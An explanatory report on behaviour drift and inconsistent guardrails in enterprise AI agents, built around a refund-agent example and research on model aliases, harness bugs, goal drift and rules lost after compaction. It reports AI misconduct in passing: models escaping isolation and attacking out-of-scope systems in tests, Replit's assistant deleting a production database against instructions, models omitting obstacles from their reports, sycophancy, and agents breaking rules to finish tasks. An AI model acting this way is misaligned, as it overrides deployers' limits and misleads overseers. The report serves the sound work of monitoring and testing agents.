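# Behaviour drift and inconsistent guardrails in enterprise AI agents

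## What are enterprise AI agents, behaviour drift and guardrails?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it carry out a task in several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and change business records. Behaviour drift is a lasting change in how an agent handles the same kind of case that nobody decided on or approved. A guardrail is any instruction, filter, check, permission or approval step meant to keep an agent within a rule, such as a cap on refunds. Some guardrails can drift too, and two teams in one company can enforce the same cap with quite different guardrails.

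Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* applies the word only to systems in which the model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots and classifiers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes any AI system with tools that allow it to act, and says the field has no agreed definition. Figures on "agents" from different sources therefore do not always cover the same kinds of systems.

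### A refund request, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a £180 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. The harness puts the shop's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, in front of the message. This prompt includes two rules: refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and pass anything above £200 to an employee. The harness then searches the shop's help pages and adds the passage on damaged goods. It also adds a note from memory that the same customer reported a broken kettle in March.

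All of this reaches the model as one long text. The model also replies in text, in this case with a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result (delivered 12 days ago) and calls the model again. The model then proposes a refund of £180. Before any money moves, a few lines of code compare the amount with the cap. This check happens at the enforcement point, the place in the system where software allows a proposed action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The refund goes through, the model writes a polite reply, and the harness saves a trace of the run, which contains the inputs, tool calls, results and guardrail decisions.

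Nearly every part of that chain has its own owner. The supplier, the company that provides the model or the agent product, can replace the model, and the shop, as the deployer, may not get to choose it. Intercom, for example, sells a customer-service agent called Fin that can issue refunds. In a customer story published by OpenAI, Intercom's team expected to need a reasoning model for this work but found that GPT-4.1 did it as reliably, faster and at lower cost. A shop that uses Fin takes the model Intercom picks. The rules may belong to people who write no code. Intercom advertises that support teams can set up refund-eligibility checks without asking engineers. Someone in another department edits the help pages, perhaps without knowing that an agent retrieves them. Engineers maintain the refund tool. The memory fills up as the agent works, and there may be nobody who edits it.

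*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists changes to prompts, tools and execution logic among the things that can alter an agent's behaviour. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness alone into eight components, including planning, memory, permissions and retries, that a team can configure and version independently. They based this division on coding agents and describe its application to other kinds of work as a hypothesis.

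Gertler and colleagues also collect evidence that the harness matters even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks in one harness and six in another. A comparison on 169 tasks provides stronger evidence, with a single package of harness changes raising the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security tests. OpenAI later reported preliminary experiments in which the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. Gertler and colleagues rightly limit that result to the evaluation that produced it.

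### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

If the same unchanged agent receives the coffee-machine request a hundred times, its answers will probably not all match. For example, 80 runs might end in a refund, 15 in a request for a photograph and 5 in a refusal. An agent's behaviour for a given kind of case is the probability distribution over these outcomes, written P(outcome | kind of case), and a single run is one draw from that distribution.

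Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated runs of an unchanged agent on the same input, and it can be large. If an agent refunds a given complaint in 80% of runs, two runs will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). So if one customer gets a refund on Monday and another with the same complaint gets none on Tuesday, that is very weak evidence of drift.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks came from a general-assistant benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. The researchers set temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where the supplier allowed it. The remaining variation in those models came from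 the systems that run them, through causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing server load.

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Five runs per task give only a rough estimate, and the score tracks success or failure, whereas a shop would care whether the agent grants or refuses a refund. Still, the results are enough to show that an agent shouldn't be judged by one run.

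Totals can also mislead because they depend on the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard and unusual cases that the agent receives. Suppose the agent refunds 90% of clear-cut claims and 30% of disputed ones. If 80% of claims are clear-cut, the overall refund rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If disputed claims then rise to half of the total, the rate drops to 60%, although the agent treats each kind of claim as before. It is worse when a change in the case mix hides a real change in behaviour. If the agent has meanwhile begun to refund 66% of disputed claims, the overall rate is 78% again, and a dashboard that shows only the total will not reveal the change.

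Behaviour drift is a lasting, unapproved change in the probability of each outcome for a fixed kind of case. Statistics on outcomes can't distinguish drift from an approved change. If the shop raises its refund cap to £300 and the agent starts to refund £250 claims, the refund rate changes as it would under drift. Telling the two apart requires a record of somebody's decision to make the change. An approved edit can also cause drift as a side effect. If a manager approves friendlier wording in the system prompt and refunds on disputed claims rise, the increase counts as drift because nobody approved it.

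Two older machine learning terms sound similar to behaviour drift. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, makes the usual distinction between data drift, a change in the inputs, and concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and the desired output. More gift returns in January would be data drift. A new law that extended the return period from 30 to 60 days would cause concept drift, because the right answer to a request on day 45 would change from refusal to acceptance. An agent that kept refusing such requests would then be wrong even though its behaviour had not drifted.

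Papers use the term "drift" in different ways. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers y. Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the term covers a change in the inputs alone ("virtual" drift) as well as a change in the correct answers ("actual" drift). Neither factor includes the system's own response. This makes little difference for a conventional classifier, which generally gives the same output for the same input until somebody retrains it. An agent's response, however, can change while the inputs and correct answers stay the same, and this is called behaviour drift. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses a similar term, "baseline behavioural drift", for ordinary variation between runs.

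### Kinds of guardrail

The refund agent could have any or all of the following.

| Kind | In the refund agent | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | A line in the system prompt tells the model to pass refunds above £200 to an employee | The model, afresh in every run |
| Classifier | A second model flags messages that look like attempts to talk the agent out of its rules | A trained model with an error rate |
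| Coded check | Software compares the proposed amount with £200 before the refund tool runs | A fixed rule |
| Permission | The agent's account with the payment system cannot pay out more than £200 | Access settings outside the model |
| Human approval | The run stops until an employee accepts or rejects the refund | A person |

Prompt instructions and classifiers depend on trained models, so they can fail, and their failure rate can change when the model changes. A coded check gives the same answer for the same amount until somebody edits it. Gertler and colleagues write that standing instructions are context for the model to take into account, and that a mandatory check has to be outside the model's discretion. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

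A coded check that looks at each refund separately will pass a £400 refund split into two of £200. Permissions differ from sandboxing, which sets a technical boundary around the files, networks and machines an agent can reach. An agent can still do unauthorised damage inside an intact sandbox. Gertler and colleagues point out that two products can both advertise a "control layer" and grant very different authority.

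OpenAI's toolkit for building agents pauses a run when an action needs human approval. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records the proposed action instead of executing it, saves the state of the run, and resumes from there once someone has decided whether to approve it. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, at least until confidence in the agent grows.

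Where a guardrail is placed matters as much as what kind it is. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent greets customers and hands refund requests to a refund agent, an input check on the refund agent never runs. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect, in this case the one that issues the refund.

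### How companies built agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams and an online survey conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams' systems, 14 were in full production and 6 were in pilots with real users. The survey drew 306 valid responses, of which the researchers kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many of the survey's percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

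Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported that their agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set the sequence of work in advance, 14 used models without training them further, and 17 built their agents in-house. In the survey, however, 61% used a ready-made framework, so building in-house may be more common among the interviewed organisations, which were mostly large and mature.

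Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, and 52% used a language model as a judge, mostly alongside people. With so few responses, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points either way on the 74%. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and instead used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live traffic.

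The missing benchmarks are probably the most important finding for drift. A fixed set of test cases is the simplest source of a baseline, a record of behaviour to compare later behaviour against. Without one, an employee who checks today's refunds one at a time may catch a bad one but not notice that the pattern has changed since the spring. Some of the teams interviewed also kept an old model running beside its replacement because newer models can break existing workflows. Long system prompts had often grown as teams added guardrails and exceptions.

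The sample leans towards the researchers' own circles because they recruited through professional networks, Berkeley events and an online course. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The study deliberately excluded agents that never reached users, and it relied on the teams' own accounts without auditing them. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported the work with gifts, and its authors include staff of IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of prevalence.

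Anthropic used its own logs to measure the autonomy of Claude Code, its coding agent, by how long it works before it stops. The median stretch stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Use of full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work.

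Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude made those classifications, and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering and a few percent at most were for customer service, so the sample is weak evidence about refund agents. Minutes of work are also not comparable with the step counts from 2025.

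### Two comparisons

Testing for drift means comparing how one agent handles the same kind of case at two times. For example, a company could compare the probability that its agent refunds a disputed £180 claim in March with the probability in September.

Checking for inconsistent guardrails means comparing two teams' agents at the same point in time. The shop's web team and its telephone-support team may each have an agent that can pay refunds. IBM, which sells tools for managing agents, describes departments that build their own with low-code software, without the rest of the company seeing. Given the same disputed claim, one of the shop's agents might refund it in 80% of runs while the other sends it to an employee every time.

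The same test cases can be used to compare one agent over time and to compare agents run by different teams. A lasting difference between an agent's results in March and September is drift unless somebody approved the change. A difference between two teams' agents may be deliberate, for example if the telephone team serves business customers on different terms, and it can exist even if neither agent has changed since launch. Drift can also make guardrails inconsistent without anyone writing different rules, as when two teams start with identical rules and models and one agent then drifts.

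## How can an agent change when the company has changed nothing?

An agent's supplier controls the model, the servers and software that run it, the safety filters around it and, in many products, the harness. A change to any of these can alter the agent's behaviour even if the deployer's prompts, tools and rules stay the same. The supplier has usually made the change on purpose and may have announced it, but a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour is still drift for a deployer that never approved the change.

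### Model names that move

A harness requests a model by name. Some names are aliases, which the supplier can redirect to a newer model. If the online shop's refund agent uses an alias and the supplier redirects it overnight, the next day's customers deal with a different model. The shop's change log has no entry to explain why disputed claims now turn out differently. A pinned version is a dated name that the supplier says will keep pointing to the same model. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o is an alias, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is a pinned version.

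In April 2025 ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them and avoid disagreement. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled it back within four days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) puts the rollback after a week. The model was labelled GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell from the label which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still held. A refund agent with the same flaw might start to accept weak claims because doing so pleases customers.

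Kirgis and colleagues also found that the behaviour of one model alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, reversed in less than two months. They compared mid-August 2025 results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, with their own tests from early October. Both rounds used the same 14 opening messages, on subjects such as conspiracies and signs of mania, and had a second language model play the user for 20 turns. In August the alias produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, agreement with delusions) as helpful behaviour (disagreement, suggestions to seek help), but in October the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful. GPT-5 graded both rounds for this comparison. Human graders, who scored only the October round, also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, with average scores per turn of 5.05 and 1.95.

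GPT-4o's alias scored about the same in both months, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and OpenAI intended gpt-5-chat-latest to change. According to its documentation, the name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. Most enterprise customers use other model names, so the retest is poor evidence of how often business agents shift, though it is good evidence of how far an alias can shift in two months. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that changes like this make safety benchmarking practically worthless, but a test of one alias can't support a conclusion that broad.

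### Pinned versions and their retirement

Ristea and Mavroudis report that suppliers' documentation presents dated model versions as immutable. But a version is available only until the supplier retires it, and lifetimes vary a great deal. In 2023 OpenAI kept its versions for a few months and required developers to switch to newer ones regularly, a practice that the commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised. Ristea and Mavroudis could still use gpt-4o-2024-05-13 in spring 2026, about two years after its date.

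Preview versions can disappear much faster. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. While the researchers were designing the test, Google changed its Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints twice, deprecating older versions as it released new ones. The May preview attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a very high rate, against Google's own policy. The June release's rate was about 50 percentage points lower in categories such as physical violence. This was an improvement, but a customer who had tested only the May preview would have had badly outdated results by the end of June.

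When a provider retires a model version, the deployer has to move its agent to a successor. The notice period determines how long the deployer has to test that successor. A deployer that gets the model through another company, as with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, has to check that company's retirement terms as well. Pinning a version replaces changes at unknown times with one change at a known time, which may be large because several updates can arrive together.

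*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early study of how much two dated versions of a model can differ. The researchers sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers tested were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Fortune (2023) reported those figures but mistakenly described them as repeated answers about one number, 17,077.

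*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the test couldn't distinguish a lost ability from a changed habit. It tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite, so each did well on one kind of number and terribly on the other. In most cases the models listed the divisions to check, then answered without doing them. According to the commentary, a model's abilities come from its long initial training, which suppliers never repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning they do regularly changes which of those abilities the model displays.

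Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half of them are prime. The March score is harder to explain by guessing alone, but the paper and the commentary used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March version could tell that 16,450 is composite because it ends in 0. The commentary excluded every number with a factor below 30. GPT-4 in March probably recognised easy composites and guessed on hard ones.

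The test shows that GPT-4 stopped following an instruction, not that it lost an ability, so the objection stands. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version did so, in replies that averaged 638 characters, while the June version mostly answered with just yes or no. The commentary itself acknowledges that this is little comfort to a business, since a prompt tuned to one version can stop working with the next.

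Run-to-run variation can't explain differences of this size. In another task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

These models are long out of date, but current upgrades also bring mixed changes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, relays the same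 pattern, with similar results on most alignment tests and more omissions of known obstacles.

After an upgrade of this kind, the shop's refund agent might overstep its authority less often but sometimes fail to mention that the delivery record didn't load. Its average score across all tests could still go up. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. A deployer with its own harness would have to notice the problem and write similar instructions itself.

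### Same name, different configuration

Pinning fixes the name and, if the supplier keeps its word, the model, but other parts of the configuration can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis include in the configuration the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the supplier's own system prompts, misuse classifiers, serving software and hardware. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i refers to in circumstances c, such as a date, region or customer account. A name is stable over a range of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. Customers can see i but cannot directly observe r(i; c).

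OpenAI's older API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) offers a partial clue by returning a "system fingerprint" with each reply. OpenAI describes this code as identifying the configuration that produced the reply. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned. They sent the same prompt from one account, in batches of 100 requests, and kept every setting constant.

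| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes in 11,600 replies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

This is good evidence that a fixed name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration. It doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour changed, because the codes contain no information about the content of the replies. OpenAI doesn't publish what alters a code, and a harmless software update might do it. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so customers are losing this source of evidence.

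An agent's replies can change when the supplier changes how it runs the model. To save memory and money, a supplier can store the model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which slightly shifts the probabilities the model uses to choose each next word. Suppose that on a disputed claim "approve" has a probability of 50.2% and "ask" has 49.8%, and that the agent always takes the likelier word. A shift of half a percentage point from "approve" to "ask" reverses the choice, and the rest of the reply follows from the new word. Such small shifts reverse only close choices, so disputed claims would be affected long before clear-cut ones. A permanent switch to fewer digits can cause drift, unlike the rounding that makes replies vary from run to run. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a company hosting somebody else's model may serve a compressed version under the original name.

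When a supplier tightens a safety filter, an agent can start getting refusals on work it used to finish. OpenAI introduced stricter cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that they may constrain some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests Astra and Sol refuse, after finding that the models had become easier to persuade to break their rules. Customers could connect these changes with a launch, but a filter that sits outside the model can also change without one, even when the customer has pinned the model name.

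### Changes to the harness: Claude Code in spring 2026

Many companies use a supplier's harness as well as its model. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, another agent product.

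| Change | In force | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of older reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

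Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in an in-product message. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision and called it the wrong tradeoff. An employee who read the message and kept working arguably approved the change, but nobody reads such a message when a job is automated.

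Less reasoning may affect conduct as well as quality. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful still behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, conduct worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan damaged the model deliberately and compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, so this is not evidence that Claude's conduct suffered at medium effort. But a company's test results at one reasoning setting may not hold at another.

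The bug of 26 March came from an attempt to save time and computing. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so each turn includes the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of recent conversations (a cache), which reduces the computing needed for the next call. After a period of inactivity, it discards the copy and has to process the whole text again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

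Instead, the harness deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers' usage allowances run out faster, because each deletion forced the system to process text again.

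Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were normal for some customers. In a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Customer service also involves long pauses. If the shop had built its refund agent on the same harness, a customer who took two hours to send a photograph of the coffee machine could have triggered the bug.

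Anthropic introduced the length limits with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3% drop in quality. That overstates the result, because Anthropic reported the figure for a single evaluation, which it didn't name.

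### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes reached different groups of users at different times. Two of them overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Their combined effect looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

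The company's tests and its employees' daily use didn't reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were running a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the product displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review, several kinds of software test and internal use. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The original evaluations were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limits.

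InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from investigating first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although its postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that people notice and correct poor work in a live session, whereas in an automated pipeline the fault may surface only several tasks later. The same delay can occur with enterprise agents that run unattended.

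Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. These measures address the particular failures of that spring, but the supplier still decides when to make changes and what to test.

The three changes did not affect customers who used only Anthropic's API. Anthropic's harness sent the lower effort setting, the instruction to delete old reasoning and the length limits to the API on the user's behalf. API customers used their own harness, so they chose their own effort setting, kept their own conversation history and wrote their own system prompt.

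Pinning the model would not have protected an Agent SDK customer, because the fault was outside the model. Anthropic released the last two fixes in Claude Code versions 2.1.101 and 2.1.116, so a company that builds on a supplier's harness has good reason to record the harness version beside the model name in every trace. A company that writes its own harness can avoid this kind of surprise from its supplier, but it can make the same mistakes with its own prompt and handling of history.

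## How do a company's own edits, and the agent's accumulated history, change its behaviour?

A deployer can cause drift by editing its agent's prompt, documents, tools or permissions. Behaviour can also change without any edit, as text from earlier work builds up in the conversation or in saved memory. A restart clears the conversation but removes few of these effects, because the harness reloads the same prompt, tools, documents and memory.

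| Cause | Example at the online shop | Does a restart remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | A manager adds "settle every request in one conversation" | No, someone has to undo the edit |
| New document | A new returns page sits beside the old one | No, someone has to remove the old page |
| Changed tool or permission | The shop raises the refund cap for Christmas and forgets to lower it | No, someone has to change the setting back |
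| Saved memory | The agent stores a note about a one-off exception | Only if the restart also clears the memory |
| Long conversation | An early instruction loses influence | Yes, until the next conversation gets as long |

The effect of a long conversation ends with the conversation, so it isn't drift in itself. It becomes drift if the agent saves what it did and reuses it, or if a session stays open for months. If customers' conversations get longer, the shop's agent may break more rules even though it hasn't changed.

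### Edits to prompts, documents and tools

The model reads all its instructions together, so a new line can weaken an old, unchanged one. The manager's line about settling every request doesn't mention money, but it conflicts with the rule that sends refunds above £200 to an employee. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested this kind of conflict with tasks that an agent couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule. A harness that pushed agents to keep going until they finished raised the violation rate in every model. The rate stayed high when the user was quiet and fell back only when the user asked questions, and many enterprise agents run with no user present to ask them.

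A new document can create a similar conflict. If the shop uploads a returns page with a 60-day limit but leaves the old 30-day page in place, the harness may retrieve both, and the model has to work out which applies. The nearest evidence is from a memory test. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions and all the information needed to answer them. The model got 36 wrong, and in 16 of those (about 5% of all questions), AI judges from two model families agreed that it had used the wrong version of a fact. Human reviewers tended to find fewer such errors. The facts came from chat histories, so the rate may be quite different for policy pages.

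Tool descriptions are also text that the harness sends to the model, and they compete with the rules for its attention. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models in conversations of up to 25 turns and found that they became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Failures rose with the amount of text, and the number of turns made hardly any difference. A company that connects twenty new tools may therefore weaken an old prohibition, and a check that looks only for required items won't detect the change.

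Permissions tend to widen because people rarely take them back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, warns that a permission granted for one purpose can silently come to cover another. Only 72 of those works dealt with authority. The survey found ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to revoke it or let it expire. For example, somebody approved the shop's Christmas refund cap for December, and it still applied in March without anyone's approval.

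### Goal drift in long runs

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the objective in its system prompt over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either maximum profit or minimum carbon emissions. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch.

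The drift score is the fraction of available money that the agent put into goal-aligned shares in an undisturbed run, minus the fraction it put there under pressure. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the agent was given only a plain statement of its goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added two sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should spend its whole budget on it. A deployer who deletes such sentences because they look redundant could bring the drift back.

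In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then had to return to cutting emissions for 10 quarters. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, though it was sometimes slow to sell its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit.

The length of the agent's history doesn't explain the drift on its own. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. Models seem to copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically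 significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the original 30-quarter test with five newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted. Their prompt was even more emphatic than the one Arike and colleagues used, which makes the two generations of models hard to compare. But GPT-4o mini still drifted under the more emphatic prompt, so the wording can't fully explain the improvement.

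The newer models did worse when they took over another model's run. Menon and colleagues gave each one a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, then let it trade for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. How much drift a model inherits depends on the task. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency-room queue, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after an equivalent takeover. A company that moves work from a cheap agent to a better one in mid-task risks passing on drift, and can avoid this by starting the second agent with a clean history.

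Correcting an agent can also require restarting it. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither experiment settles how the models of late 2026 behave.

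### Rules that fade or vanish

Tests on somewhat newer models suggest that they still follow ordinary rules less reliably in long conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product above $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones for $349. Five of the seven models tested failed on numerical limits like this. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models follow rules less well when the rules arrive one after another than when they arrive together. When rules were added or replaced at random points in a conversation, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

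An agent can also lose a rule altogether. When a conversation gets too long, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary written to keep the task moving may leave out a standing rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models and nine prohibited actions, such as a purchase above $100. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. For the spending limit alone, the violation rate rose by 43 percentage points.

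Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In 81 runs that Chen had several AI judges examine, agents never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main test, but in a smaller test it broke them in 53% of runs when working from DeepSeek's summaries. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and longer ones kept the rule more often.

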